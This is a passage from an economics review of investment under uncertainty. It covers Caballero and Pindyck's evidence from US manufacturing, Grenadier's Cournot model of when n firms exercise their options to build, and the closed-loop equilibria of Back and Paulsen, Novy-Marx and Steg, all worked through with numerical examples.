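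Scrapping has a similar effect. Suppose a unit costs 100 and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 150 or 50, and its owner can scrap it for 70. The owner will keep a good unit and scrap a bad one, so a new unit is worth 110 on average. Greater variation between units would make it worth more. The scrap value also limits the loss from a fall in demand, so it weakens the effect of shared uncertainty. A guaranteed minimum price would limit that loss too, but it would not help an owner whose unit is merely unproductive.

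Scrap value protects owners against a shock that hits the whole industry only if it comes from outside the industry. Resale does not help the owner of a steel plant because the buyers would be other steel firms hit by the same shock.

Frontier AI developers share some uncertainties, such as whether customers will pay enough for more capable models. If many developers competed, this shared uncertainty would raise the revenue they all required before building, so the whole industry would wait longer. A developer's uncertainty about whether its own training run will succeed would not have this effect, unless the developer could find out before paying.

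### Can uncertainty speed up investment?

Economists have disagreed about whether uncertainty delays competitive investment at all, because firms can adjust pickers and other flexible inputs. In *On the Sign of the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, Caballero (1991) found that uncertainty makes a competitive firm invest more if it can adjust its workforce to the price, even if it can never sell its capital. Richard Hartman and Andrew Abel had reached the same conclusion for firms that can reduce their capital as cheaply as they increase it.

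In Caballero's model, a competitive firm whose wages take half its revenue earns profit proportional to the square of the price. A price that is equally likely to be 12 or 4 therefore brings 25% more profit on average than a certain price of 8. Irreversibility does not deter the firm, because with constant returns to scale, capital installed today doesn't make capital installed later less profitable. It does for a firm with market power, because the extra output lowers the firm's own price. In Caballero's simulations, uncertainty reduces investment for a firm that faces a demand elasticity of 2.5 and finds it much more expensive to reduce its capital than to add to it.

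Caballero's calculation takes the behaviour of the price as given. This is reasonable for one small firm, but it leaves out entry by other firms. If rivals enter whenever the price would exceed 8, the possible prices are 8 and 4 instead of 12 and 4. Average profit is then 37.5% lower than at a certain price of 8, even though profit still depends on the square of the price.

In *A Note on Competitive Investment under Uncertainty*, Pindyck (1991) shows that this reversal is general when firms plan over an infinite horizon. Uncertainty can make a unit of capital more valuable by giving the firm more to respond to, but irreversibility and free entry create a larger cost, so uncertainty reduces investment. In his article, Caballero had already acknowledged that Pindyck had compelling arguments against applying its experiment to perfect competition with fully irreversible investment. Caballero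 and Pindyck's joint model leaves out flexible inputs to isolate the effect of entry.

### Evidence from US manufacturing

Caballero and Pindyck use data on US manufacturing from 1958 to 1986 to find out how much shared uncertainty matters in practice. The data cover all 20 broad industries (two-digit codes in the official classification, such as food) and 443 of the 450 narrower ones (four-digit codes, such as flour milling). They use figures for output, capital, labour, materials and prices to estimate how much an extra unit of capital would have earned in each industry each year.

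In the broad industries, the yearly volatility of these earnings is around 10%, ranging from 6% in food to 25% in primary metals. It is typically two or three times as high in the narrow industries, where more of the variation is likely to be specific to one line of business. The 1992 version gives the example of a narrow industry with 20% volatility inside a broad one with 10%. The part specific to the narrow industry then has a volatility of about 17%, because the variances of the two parts add up to the total variance.

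Caballero and Pindyck put these volatilities into their entry rule and compare the required return with the ordinary cost of capital, r + h − μ, which is 5.5% here. They describe the premium as about 5 or 6 percentage points for the broad industries and about 12 for the narrow ones, although the narrow figures in their table average closer to 10.

The premium for the broad industries would be 3.5 points even with no volatility, because the benchmark of 5.5%, like the break-even trigger, leaves out the effect of entry on growth. Volatility of 10% adds only 1.1 points, and volatility of 20% adds 3.6. The figure for the narrow industries rests on the assumption that all of their volatility is shared. If some of it is specific to individual units, the model implies a smaller premium.

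Caballero and Pindyck cannot observe the return that firms require, so they estimate it from each industry's best years. Entry should keep earnings from rising far above the level at which firms invest, so the highest earnings should be close to that level. They compare earnings in the best year, the best three years and the best six years with the industry's average, and test whether these peaks are higher in more volatile industries.

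For the broad industries, a rise in yearly volatility from 0.1 to 0.2 is associated with a required return about 20% higher, for example 36% instead of 30%. The effect is about half as large for the narrow industries, which would fit the theory if much of their volatility is unit-specific. Caballero and Pindyck note that even the larger estimate is smaller than the effects predicted in studies of single projects. In the running example, where demand does not grow and plants last forever, the same rise in volatility increases the trigger by 40%, from 5.7 to 8.

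Caballero and Pindyck warn that these regressions do not test the model and give "at best suggestive numbers". A more volatile series will usually have higher peaks, whether or not firms wait to invest. By a rough calculation, if an industry's earnings in the 29 years were independent random draws, the best year would exceed the average by about 1.4 times the volatility of the yearly changes. If earnings followed a random walk with no ceiling, the figure would be about 3.7. The estimates based on the best year are 2.3 for the broad industries and 1.5 for the narrow ones, so chance alone could produce them.

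To avoid the problem, the 1992 version uses earnings from the years when each industry's capital grew most. This lowers the estimated increase in the required return from about 18% to 12%, and only the measure based on the six years of strongest growth gives a statistically significant result. In a direct comparison of the two kinds of volatility, with earnings measured over those six years, the coefficient is 1.87 on broad-industry volatility and 0.02 on narrow-industry volatility. The theory predicts this difference, but the estimates come from only 20 industries.

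Other data support the broader claim that uncertainty reduces investment. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* studies individual US manufacturing firms and finds a negative relationship, with no sign of the positive effect that flexible inputs could produce. It also finds no evidence that firms invest less because shareholders demand compensation for risk. *Economic Instability and Aggregate Investment* (Pindyck and Solimano, 1993) compares countries and finds that volatility in the profitability of capital has a moderate effect on investment, which is largest in developing countries. Neither study separates uncertainty that firms share from uncertainty specific to each firm, so the comparison of 20 industries is still the best evidence for that distinction.

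## How does the value of waiting fall as the number of firms grows?

Many industries that build expensive, long-lived plants have only a few firms, each large enough that its own new plants lower the price. *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2002) models such an industry, with n identical firms and no further entry. The firms sell the same product at a common price and can add capacity in steps as small as they like. Grenadier concluded that competition "drastically erodes the value of the option to wait".

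In the running example, a monopolist would wait to build until the price reached 24. Two firms would build at 12 and ten firms at about 8.6. The trigger never falls below the competitive level of 8, however many firms there are.

### Cournot competition

The firms compete as Antoine Augustin Cournot described in 1838. Each firm decides how much to sell, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. The industry is in equilibrium when no firm could earn more by selling a different amount, given what the others sell.

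Suppose the firms in the running example could rent plants by the year. A plant that costs 100 would rent for 4 when the interest rate is 4%. Two firms have 50 plants each, and the price is 6. If one of them rents another plant, industry capacity grows by 1% and, with γ = 1.5, the price falls by two-thirds of a per cent, or 0.04. The firm earns 6 from the new plant but loses 0.04 on each of its other 50, or 2 in total. Its revenue therefore rises by 4, which equals the rent, so it has no reason to expand or shrink.

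The lower price also reduces revenue from the rival's 50 plants, but the firm ignores that loss. A monopolist with all 100 plants would bear the whole loss and would stop expanding at a price of 12, where another plant would bring in 12 but reduce revenue from the existing ones by 8. A firm with a negligible share of the market loses almost nothing on its other plants, so an industry of such firms expands until the price is 4.

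With rented plants, the price is 12 with one firm, 6 with two and 4 with very many. With irreversible plants, the triggers are twice as high, at 24, 12 and 8.

### The trigger with n firms

Let q be one firm's capacity and s = q/Q its share of the industry's. The firm's revenue is P·q. A small addition to its capacity sells at the price P, but also lowers the price by P/(γQ) per unit added, and the firm loses that amount on each of the q units it already has. Its marginal revenue, which is the revenue it gains per unit added, is therefore

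P − q·P/(γQ) = P(1 − s/γ).

The calculation holds the rivals' capacity fixed. Each firm in Grenadier's model commits at the start to a plan that responds to demand but not to what the others build. Back and Paulsen (2009) criticise this assumption in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*.

While nobody is building, shares don't change, so marginal revenue is a constant fraction of the price and has the same drift and volatility. The firm's decision about its next unit is then the lone firm's problem from the start of this report, with marginal revenue in place of the price. It should build when marginal revenue reaches p*, which happens when the price reaches

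P = p*/(1 − s/γ).

Novy-Marx gives this rule for a firm of any size. If all n firms are the same size, s is 1/n and they all build at

p* · nγ/(nγ − 1).

This trigger is also a ceiling on the price, because the firms add capacity whenever demand would push the price above it. A plant at a ceiling of 8 is worth 100, and its value at the ceiling is proportional to the ceiling. With a ceiling of 12 it is worth 150. The option premium is therefore the percentage by which the trigger exceeds p*, which is

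1/(nγ − 1).

This premium allows for everyone's future investment, including the firm's own.

Two firms in the running example wait until the price reaches 12 before building, even though at a lower price a new plant would already be worth more than its cost. At a price of 12, the new plant is worth 150, but it lowers the value of its owner's existing plants by 50. The owner therefore gains 100, which is what the plant costs.

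The table shows the triggers and premia for the running example and for a more elastic demand, with γ = 1.8.

| Number of firms | Trigger, γ = 1.5 | Premium, γ = 1.5 | Trigger, γ = 1.8 | Premium, γ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 200% | 18 | 125% |
| 2 | 12 | 50% | 11.1 | 38% |
| 3 | 10.3 | 29% | 9.8 | 23% |
| 5 | 9.2 | 15% | 9.0 | 13% |
| 10 | 8.6 | 7% | 8.5 | 6% |
| Infinitely many | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

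Most of the premium disappears by the time an industry has three firms. It falls from 200% with one firm to 50% with two and 29% with three. Going from five firms to ten lowers it by only 8 percentage points.

More elastic demand lowers the premium because a new plant then reduces the price by less. The effect is large for a monopolist but small when there are ten firms. Steg shows that the firms' values are finite only if γ is less than β, which is 2 here, so the table could not go much beyond γ = 1.8. With γ above that limit, a boom in demand would bring so much profitable new capacity that its total value would be infinite even after discounting.

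Adding a second firm can have an even larger effect when demand is less elastic. With γ = 1, selling more never raises a monopolist's revenue, so a monopolist that already has some capacity would never build, while two firms would build at 16. In general, the formula requires nγ to be greater than 1. Otherwise, competition among the n firms is too weak to make any of them expand.

### Excess delay and efficient delay

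The monopolist's trigger of 24 is six times the break-even price of 4. Uncertainty accounts for a factor of two, since it raises the trigger from 4 to 8 even when no firm can influence the price. Market power accounts for the remaining factor of three, from 8 to 24. As the number of firms grows, the market power factor falls toward one, while the uncertainty factor stays at two.

A planner would also build at 8, so competition removes only the inefficient part of the monopolist's wait, from 8 to 24. Starting from a price of 4, the chance that anything is ever built is one in six with a monopolist, one in three with two firms, and one in two in a competitive industry.

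The next table compares what the firms and society gain from new plants. It starts from one unit of capacity and a price of 4, and discounts all gains to the present. The profit in the third column is the value of new plants when they are built, minus their cost. It leaves out the losses new plants cause existing ones.

| Number of firms | Capacity once demand has reached a given peak, compared with perfect competition | Firms' total profit on new plants | Society's gain from new plants |
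|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| 2 | 54% | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 69% | 13.0 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 81% | 8.7 | 73.7 |
| 10 | 90% | 4.7 | 74.7 |
| Infinitely many | 100% | 0 | 75.0 |

Adding a second firm removes three-quarters of the harm a monopolist does by waiting too long. With three firms, society already gets 95% of the greatest possible gain.

Profits fall more slowly than the premium suggests. A monopolist makes four times as much on each new plant as two competing firms do, 200 instead of 50. But it builds each plant only when demand is twice as strong, and a dollar payable at that point is worth a quarter as much today. The total profit on new plants is therefore the same, 16.7. (The exact match is an accident of the numbers in the running example.)

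The monopolist could make more on its new plants, 18.75, by building at 16, but it prefers 24 because waiting longer also protects the value of the plant it already has. That plant is worth 91.7 if the ceiling is 24, 83.3 if it is 12 and 75 if it is 8. Old and new plants together are worth 108.3 to a monopolist, 100 to two firms and 75 to the owners in a competitive industry. Two firms together keep three-quarters of the extra value that a monopolist gets from its market power, and five firms keep a little over a third.

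Whether a second firm removes "most of the value of waiting" depends on which value is meant. It removes most of the excess delay and most of the profit per plant at the time of building, but the industry's total value to its owners falls much more gradually as the number of firms grows.

### How close is investment to zero net present value?

Grenadier writes in the abstract that competition leads firms to invest "at very near the zero net present value threshold". The trigger can still stay above 8, because this net present value allows for future investment, as it did in the competitive industry. With ten firms, a plant at the trigger is worth 107 by this measure, but an analyst who projects today's price forward would value it at 214.

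Even so, "very near" is too strong for industries with few firms. In the running example, the premium falls below 10% only once there are eight firms, and below 1% only once there are 68. With five firms, the premium is still 15%, which is far below the single firm's 100% but would be an excellent return on a large project.

More strangely, the premium doesn't depend on uncertainty. The formula 1/(nγ − 1) contains neither volatility nor the interest rate. If volatility in the running example were 10% instead of 20%, two firms would build at 8.5 instead of 12, but their premium would still be 50%. With no volatility, they would build at 6 and the premium would still be 50%, even though they would learn nothing by waiting.

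By contrast, the lone firm's premium, 1/(β − 1), disappears when volatility and drift are both zero. That firm has an exclusive right to one small unit, and no later units will reduce its value. In Grenadier's industry, more units always follow when demand rises, and this expansion removes the part of the premium that comes from uncertainty, even if a monopolist builds them all. The remainder is the ordinary profit margin of a Cournot industry. As a share of a plant's value, it is 1/(nγ), the same margin over cost that the firms would earn if they rented their plants.

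Writers disagree about why this margin shrinks as firms are added. Aguerrevere (2006), whose *Real Options, Product Market Competition, and Asset Returns* extends Grenadier's model, argues that a firm facing more competition invests earlier to avoid losing the opportunity to its rivals. Steg attributes the decline to the Cournot effect, "not explicit preemption", which fits the model better. Rivals' plans are fixed in the model, so a firm cannot protect an opportunity by building sooner. It builds earlier than a monopolist only because other firms bear more of the resulting fall in price.

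### Why the smallest firm builds first

A firm's trigger rises with its market share, so firms of different sizes do not build at the same time. Suppose one of two firms owns 70% of the industry's capacity and the other 30%. Under the rule p*/(1 − s/γ), the large firm would build at a price of 15 and the small one at 10. The small firm therefore does all the building, and its new plants keep the price from reaching 15.

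The small firm's trigger rises as it grows, and the large firm's trigger falls as its share shrinks. The two triggers meet at 12, when the firms are the same size, and from then on both build together. Demand has to grow by 50% after the small firm starts building for the firms to become equal. Since demand in the running example has no upward drift, there is a one-in-three chance that this never happens. In a 1998 study of a similar duopoly, the economist Fridrik Baldursson also found that firms of different sizes may take a long time to become equal.

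Steg proved in 2009 that the smallest firm always goes first in this kind of industry, however demand fluctuates. If the large firm builds a unit today and the small firm waits until next year, the large firm's marginal revenue from having the unit a year earlier must at least cover a year's interest on its cost. But the small firm would get a higher marginal revenue from the same unit over that year, because it has fewer existing plants earning the lower price, so it would do better to build today as well. Steg reported in 2012 that the published version covers any initial sizes and allows demand to jump. The result requires all the firms to have the same costs, and a large firm that could build much more cheaply than its rivals might well go first.

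When firms differ in size, counting them can be misleading. In an industry whose three firms have 60%, 30% and 10% of capacity, the smallest firm builds at a price of 8.6, as it would in an industry of ten equal firms. But once it had grown to the size of the second firm, each of the two would have 25% of capacity and would build at 9.6.

An outsider has no plants to protect. If newcomers could enter at the same cost, they would do so at 8, and the premium would disappear however few firms were already in the industry. The premia in the table therefore depend on something that permanently keeps new firms out, such as control of a scarce resource.

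### Solving the model as if firms were myopic

In principle, each firm has to choose a plan for every possible future course of demand, knowing that its rivals are doing the same. Grenadier avoids this problem by extending Leahy's myopic firm to an industry with few firms. This firm knows that its next unit will lower the price, but assumes that no one, itself included, will ever build again. It only has to decide when to add one unit, which is a standard option problem. It chooses the same moment as a firm that takes all later building into account.

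*Market-Entry Sequencing under Uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Huchzermeier and Trigeorgis, 2010) gives a short proof for an industry in which each firm enters once, with a single large plant. As in the argument for a competitive industry, rivals' later entry reduces the value of entering now and of entering a little later by the same amount, so it cannot change which is better.

The proof works for any pattern of demand in which firms can predict future demand as well from its current level as from all the information available to them. It also requires rivals to enter when they planned to, whatever the firm does. If entering early could deter a rival from entering, the myopic firm would miss that advantage.

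The two mistakes from the competitive industry cancel here for the same reason. With two firms, a price of 12 and volatility of 20%, the myopic firm values a new plant's marginal revenue at 200 instead of its true value of 100. It also values its option to wait at 100, although the right to postpone that one plant is worth nothing extra, given everything that will be built later. Both errors are 100, so the firm builds at the correct price of 12.

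Steg reaches the same triggers without myopic firms by applying the planner's two conditions to each firm's marginal revenue. One more unit must never be worth more than it costs, and it must be worth exactly its cost whenever the firm builds. With more firms, each owns a smaller share of the existing plants, so the loss on those plants matters less. With infinitely many firms, this loss vanishes, leaving the condition for a competitive industry.

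This method also shows that the number of firms has the same effect when demand does not follow a geometric Brownian motion. Steg lets demand jump upward at random as well as drift and fluctuate. The competitive trigger changes, but n firms still wait for nγ/(nγ − 1) times that trigger. Aïd, Basei and Ferrari (2023), in *A Stationary Mean-Field Equilibrium Model of Irreversible Investment in a Two-Regime Economy*, note that Grenadier had already found explicit triggers for several standard models of demand.

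The formula depends on the shape of the demand curve. Constant elasticity makes marginal revenue the same fraction of the price at every level of output, so the trigger does not change as the industry grows. With a straight-line demand curve, for example, both the fraction and the trigger would change with output.

### Plants that take time to build

In the model so far, a new plant starts producing as soon as the firm pays for it. Grenadier also extended the analysis to construction lags. These seem to complicate the problem seriously, because firms must then track how many plants are under way and when each will open, as well as the current price.

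The problem becomes simpler if firms count plants under construction as though they were already finished. Suppose every plant takes three years to build. The plants open three years from now will be those that are already open or under construction today, so industry capacity at that date is known and only demand is uncertain. A firm can work out the price that today's demand would support with all those plants open, and use this projected price in place of the actual one.

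The firm pays for its plant today but receives its income three years later. In the running example, where demand has no drift, the delay reduces the value of the income by about 11%, so the trigger must be about 13% higher.

| Number of firms | Trigger without a lag | Trigger for the projected price, with a three-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 27.1 |
| 2 | 12 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Infinitely many | 8 | 9.0 |

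A lag raises all the triggers in the same proportion and leaves the premia unchanged, so it doesn't affect how quickly the value of waiting falls as the number of firms grows.

If new plants could open immediately, the trigger would be a ceiling on the actual price. With a construction lag, it is a ceiling only on the projected price, and the actual price can go well above it while plants are being built. Suppose a competitive industry is at its trigger of 9 and demand grows by 20% over the next year. Firms start enough new plants to keep the projected price at 9, but the price customers pay rises to 10.8 before those plants begin to open. A high price during a boom may therefore mean only that new plants are still under construction.

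The separation between lags and the number of firms depends on assuming that firms' plans ignore rivals' moves. In the multiperiod game of *The Effect of Time-to-Build on Strategic Investment under Uncertainty*, a lag changes the trade-off between committing early and keeping the option to wait. It can also lead firms to invest in several steps, whereas in most earlier models of this kind each firm invested only once.

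### When firms can leave plants idle

Joseph Williams had studied a related problem in real estate in 1993, in which a limited number of owners decide when to develop their land. Grenadier's model is easier to solve, which helped others extend it.

Aguerrevere adds a running cost and lets firms leave plants idle when demand is weak. Firms with market power idle some plants well before the price falls to the running cost, because selling less keeps the price up. They cut output as soon as the price would otherwise drop below nγ/(nγ − 1) times the running cost. If running a plant cost 3 a year and γ were 1.5, the lowest price would be 9 with a monopolist, 4.5 with two firms, and about 3.2 with ten.

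The price then has a floor as well as a ceiling, and both are lower when there are more firms. Aguerrevere had found in an earlier paper (2003) that prices are more volatile in industries with more firms if firms can adjust how much of their capacity they use. Competition can therefore make prices more uncertain for customers, even as it leads firms to invest sooner.

Aguerrevere's main interest is the stock market. A firm's value comes partly from its existing plants and partly from its opportunities to expand. Existing plants are riskier to own in an industry with many firms, because each has less power to support the price when demand falls. Opportunities to expand are riskier still, since their value changes by a larger percentage than demand does, but they make up less of a firm's value when it has many rivals. The model predicts that investors earn higher average returns in less concentrated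 industries when demand is low, and in more concentrated industries when demand is high.

Aguerrevere compares this with a 2005 study by Kewei Hou and David Robinson, who found higher average returns in less concentrated industries. Their finding matches the prediction for weak demand, but Hou and Robinson suggested two other explanations. Less concentrated industries may innovate more, which is risky, and barriers to entry may protect firms in concentrated industries from swings in demand. Average returns alone cannot distinguish these explanations from Aguerrevere's. A better test would be whether less concentrated industries have lower returns when demand is strong.

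## What if firms can react to each other's investments?

Two firms in Grenadier's model wait for a price of 12 and earn a premium of 50%. This result depends on each firm keeping to its plan whatever the other builds. Economists call such a plan an open-loop strategy because it responds to demand but not to rivals. A closed-loop strategy also responds to rivals' actual capacity. Back and Paulsen showed that Grenadier's triggers are not an equilibrium in closed-loop strategies, because a firm that invests a little early can take over its rivals' growth.

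### When one firm jumps ahead

Suppose firms A and B own 50 plants each and the price is 12. Demand then grows by 6.6%, which leaves room for ten more plants at that price. Each firm plans to build five, but A builds ten just before B acts.

If B has an open-loop strategy, it builds its five plants even if A builds first. The industry then ends up with 115 plants instead of 110, and the price falls to 11.65. At this trigger, an extra plant adds no more to A's value than it costs, so A has no reason to build before B.

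If B instead builds only when the price would otherwise rise above 12, it builds nothing, because A's ten plants have already absorbed the growth in demand. A's five extra plants replace the five B would have built, so the price stays the same. The extra plants cost A 500 and are worth 150 each, or 750 in total, so A gains 250.

A can repeat this whenever demand reaches a new high. With 100 plants in the industry and a price of 12, the profit on all future plants has a present value of 15,000. A would get half of that if it shared the growth with B, and all of it if it always built first.

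### Why B would not keep to its plan

An open-loop strategy can hold B to a plan that is no longer its best choice. Once A has 60 plants, B would do better to build about 4.3 plants than the planned 5, because the price is lower than it expected. If A built far too many plants, B's plan could even require it to build at a loss. Novy-Marx sees no obvious way for a firm to bind itself to such a plan.

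In *Preemptive Capacity Investment under Uncertainty*, Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis (2011) trace the problem to the firm's assumption, in Grenadier's model, that each rival always owns exactly as much capacity as it does. This makes the firm's plan depend only on demand and its own capacity, even though it seems to account for its rivals' capacity. They argue that a firm would follow such a plan only if it had committed itself in advance or could not see what its rivals were building.

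B's small adjustment, from 5 plants to 4.3, is enough to give A a reason to depart from the Cournot outcome. Suppose the firms start at equal sizes and each applies the Cournot rule to its actual market share. Novy-Marx's formulas then imply that B cuts back by one plant for every seven extra plants that A builds. The price falls by less than it would if B kept to its plan, so each extra plant is worth about 107 to A and costs 100.

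The result depends on the elasticity of demand, γ. When γ is between ½ and 1, B responds to A's extra plants by building more of its own. A then loses money by investing first, so both firms can safely wait for the Cournot price.

### Two firms and no premium

If B expects A to build just before the price reaches 12, B does better to build at 11.9, and then A does better to build at 11.8. Each step is profitable between 12 and 8 because a plant is still worth more than it costs. The undercutting stops at 8, where a plant taken from a rival is worth exactly its cost of 100. In a competitive industry, this undercutting never starts, because a firm that enters below 8 loses money.

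Back and Paulsen found closed-loop strategies that are best responses to each other and lead all firms to invest at zero net present value. Under these strategies, "the option to delay investment has zero value", and two firms are enough to produce the competitive trigger, which Grenadier's formula reaches only with infinitely many firms.

Closed-loop strategies are hard to define precisely because firms in these models build in tiny amounts at the moments when demand sets a record, so a rate of building per day or per year has no meaning. In 2024 Steg solved this by giving each firm a minimum capacity for every combination of demand and rival capacity. The firm builds just enough to keep its capacity at or above the highest minimum it has encountered so far. In equilibrium, the investment path must be the best one for each firm among all the paths its rival's strategy allows.

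Steg also requires the equilibrium to be Markov perfect. "Markov" means a firm's strategy depends only on the current state (demand and the two firms' capacities), not on how the industry got there. "Perfect" means the strategy is the firm's best choice in every state, including states that arise only if someone makes a mistake. A firm therefore cannot deter its rival with a threat it would not want to carry out.

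One of Steg's theorems covers two firms with equal costs and a demand elasticity γ between 1 and β, as in the running example. If both firms build whenever the price reaches a constant trigger C, their strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium only when C equals p*, and all investment then has zero net present value. The reasoning is as follows.

1. If one firm holds back at C, the other builds. Total capacity and the price therefore follow the same path whoever builds, and each firm's existing plants are worth the same.
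2. The firms care about who builds only because of the profit or loss on new plants. In the running example, a new plant is worth 12.5 × C and costs 100.
3. If C is above 8, new plants are profitable and each firm's best plan is to build all of them. They cannot both do so.
4. If C is below 8, new plants lose money and each firm wants to leave them to the other. But the strategies require someone to build.
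5. If C is 8, new plants break even, so any division of them suits both firms. Neither can gain by building sooner, because at a lower price a plant is worth less than 100.

### How the smaller firm restrains the larger one

Novy-Marx constructs closed-loop equilibria in which two firms keep a positive premium. The price that triggers each firm's investment depends on its share of the industry's capacity. Suppose both firms wait for a price of 12 when they have equal capacity, and A then expands to 60 plants while B has 50. B is now willing to build at 11.39. A has more plants, but B's lower trigger reduces the price ceiling on A's output until B catches up. Novy-Marx sets B's trigger just low enough that A gains nothing by expanding first.

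B is willing to build at this price because it is the smaller firm and would lose less money on its existing plants. It would build at 11.48 even under the ordinary Cournot rule, so it only has to build at a slightly lower price to restrain A. If B's share were below about 38%, the Cournot rule alone would be enough.

This reverses a familiar argument about irreversible investment. In the late 1970s, Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit developed models in which a leader builds more than it otherwise would and so permanently discourages a follower. Novy-Marx finds that this strategy works only if demand never changes and plants never wear out. Otherwise there is always another plant to build, and the smaller firm can commit itself by building it first.

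The size of the premium depends on how each firm responds to the other. Suppose two equal firms are at their trigger, and A builds one plant more than it had planned. Let R be the number of extra plants that B builds in response, which is negative if B cuts back. The industry then grows by 1 + R extra plants, and A bears half of the resulting loss on existing plants. The extra plant just breaks even for A when the price is

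P = p* / (1 − (1 + R)/(2γ)).

For two firms in the running example, this gives:

| Price at which equal firms build | B's response if A builds one extra plant | Option premium |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | builds 1 fewer | 0 |
| 10 | builds 0.4 fewer | 25% |
| 12 | keeps to its plan | 50% |
| 24 | builds 1 more | 200% |

The strategies in which the smaller firm restrains the larger one can support any trigger from 8 to 12. The firms earn most at 12, where a small extra investment by one does not change what the other builds. Grenadier assumed that firms do not respond, whereas here B keeps to its plan because doing so is in its interest. These strategies cannot support a trigger above 12, because the smaller firm would want to build before the price got that high and could not commit to waiting.

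The last row of the table comes from a different strategy, which lets two firms share a monopoly. Firms of equal size wait for the monopoly price of 24, but a firm that falls behind follows the Cournot rule. If A builds a plant when the price is 20, B becomes the smaller firm and immediately builds one too. A's decision therefore adds two plants to the industry, and A bears half the loss from both. A loses as much as a monopolist would by adding one plant, so it waits until the price reaches 24.

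### A trigger that falls as the larger firm grows

Steg proves that two firms can also keep a premium by using a trigger that depends on the size of the larger firm. Let L be the larger firm's capacity and c a constant that is zero or positive. Both firms build when the price reaches

p* + c/L.

Steg also proves that these strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium if each firm starts with a capacity of at least c(2γ − 1)/p*. If one firm is smaller, it alone adds capacity until it catches up, and then the two grow together.

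Suppose c is 100 and each firm has 50 plants. The trigger is 8 + 100/50, or 10. It falls to 9 once each firm has 100 plants, and to 8.5 once each has 200.

To see why A does not jump ahead, compare its income at the trigger before and after it expands.

1. With 50 plants and a price of 10, A earns 500 a year. In this equilibrium, a further rise in demand leads only to new plants that add as much to A's value as they cost. A is therefore worth 12.5 times its current income, the same multiple as a competitive plant at its price ceiling. This comes to 6,250.
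2. If A builds the next ten plants alone, it has 60 plants and the trigger falls to 9.67. When the price is at the new trigger, A earns 580 a year and is worth 7,250.
3. A's value has risen by 1,000, which is exactly what the ten plants cost.

If the trigger had stayed at 10 for good, the ten plants would have been worth 1,250, and A would have profited by 250 from jumping ahead. The lower trigger removes this profit by reducing the price that all of A's plants can earn in future. More generally, the larger firm's income at the trigger is p*L + c. Expanding raises only the first term, by just enough to pay for the new plants.

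B is now the smaller firm and builds until it also has 60 plants. B makes a profit on its new plants because they do not change the size of the larger firm and so do not lower the trigger. B would prefer to wait for a higher price, but if it waited, A would build instead.

The minimum starting capacity keeps the trigger from rising above the price at which the smaller firm would build under the Cournot rule. If the trigger were higher, the smaller firm would build before the price reached it. In the running example, each firm must start with at least c/4 plants, so c can be at most 200 if the two firms start with 50 plants each.

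| c | Trigger with 50 plants each | Premium | Trigger with 100 plants each | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 13% | 9 | 7% |
| 200 | 12 | 23% | 10 | 13% |

These premiums are smaller than those under a constant price ceiling. A plant built at a price of 10 would be worth 125 if the ceiling stayed at 10, but it is worth only 113 because the ceiling falls as the firms grow. If demand keeps growing, the premium eventually disappears, whereas two equal firms that start with a premium of 50% under Novy-Marx's strategies keep it however large the industry becomes.

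Steg finds the equilibrium with no premium "much less reasonable" than those with a positive c, because its firms build even though they are indifferent between building and not building. Both firms also earn more when c is higher, which is a reason to expect some premium to survive but does not determine how large c will be. Novy-Marx also takes no position on which equilibrium firms will choose.

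Two firms in the running example can therefore have a premium of 0, 13%, 50% or 200% with the same costs and demand. When firms can invest in small amounts, the premium, and with it the profit from the right to wait, depends on what firms can observe and how they expect each other to respond, as well as on how many firms there are.

The dispute about open-loop strategies matters less when there are many firms. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues cite a 1988 result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine that closed-loop outcomes approach open-loop ones as the number of players grows. With ten firms in the running example, Grenadier's trigger of 8.6 is already close to the competitive trigger of 8.

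### What firms need to know about each other

The equilibrium with no premium requires the least information, because each firm builds when the price reaches 8 and does not need to know who owns which plants.

Firms can sustain a premium in a closed-loop equilibrium only if they also know each other's capacity. The firms in Novy-Marx's model respond to market shares, and those in Steg's respond to the size of the larger firm. Firms may not be able to infer either from the price alone, which can fall because a rival has built more plants or because demand has weakened. If A could hide its ten extra plants in Steg's example, B would keep using a trigger of 10, and A would profit from jumping ahead.

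Some strategies also require firms to know each other's capacity exactly. If the two firms sharing a monopoly observe each other's capacity with even the slightest error, each may think it has fallen behind and build a plant to catch up, which leads the other to build as well. Novy-Marx shows that they would immediately add enough capacity to lower the price from 24 to 12, ending the shared monopoly. The strategies in which the smaller firm restrains the larger one do not break down because of such small errors.

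Steg's proof assumes that firms know each other's capacity exactly, but small errors would have only small effects on the trigger. For example, with c at 100, if B thought that A had 51 plants instead of 50, B would lower its trigger by only 0.04.

Firms that cannot observe each other may do better than firms that can. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues note that open-loop strategies are appropriate when firms never learn of their rivals' moves or have committed to an investment path. Two such firms would build at 12 and earn a premium of 50%. If they could react to each other, they might end up at 8 with no premium. But complete secrecy is hard to achieve in a market with a public price, because a firm that can measure demand can work out its rival's capacity.

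Whether society gains when firms can see each other's moves depends partly on the size of the plants. With small plants, undercutting can bring two firms' trigger down to the efficient level of 8. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues find that society loses when two firms can each build only one large plant. In their model, firms that can't react to each other enter at the times that maximise the model's measure of social surplus. When they can react, each tries to enter before the other, so the first firm enters too early. On average, neither earns more than it would by entering second.

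## Can the option keep its value among many firms?

Rivals can drive the option premium to zero when they can build whatever a waiting firm has put off. Titman (1985), in *Urban Land Prices Under Uncertainty*, studies a market where they cannot. Land in the Westwood district of Los Angeles had sold for more than $100 a square foot, yet the University of California kept a parking lot there. It could have put the parking in a structure on a third of the site and sold the rest. Private investors, who presumably wanted to maximise their wealth, also left valuable lots empty.

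Titman's explanation is that an empty lot is an option on several possible buildings. Suppose a lot can hold six condominium units that cost $80,000 each to build or nine that cost $90,000 each. Units sell for $100,000 today and will sell for $120,000 or $90,000 next year. A finished unit earns $8,000 a year in rent, and the interest rate is 12%.

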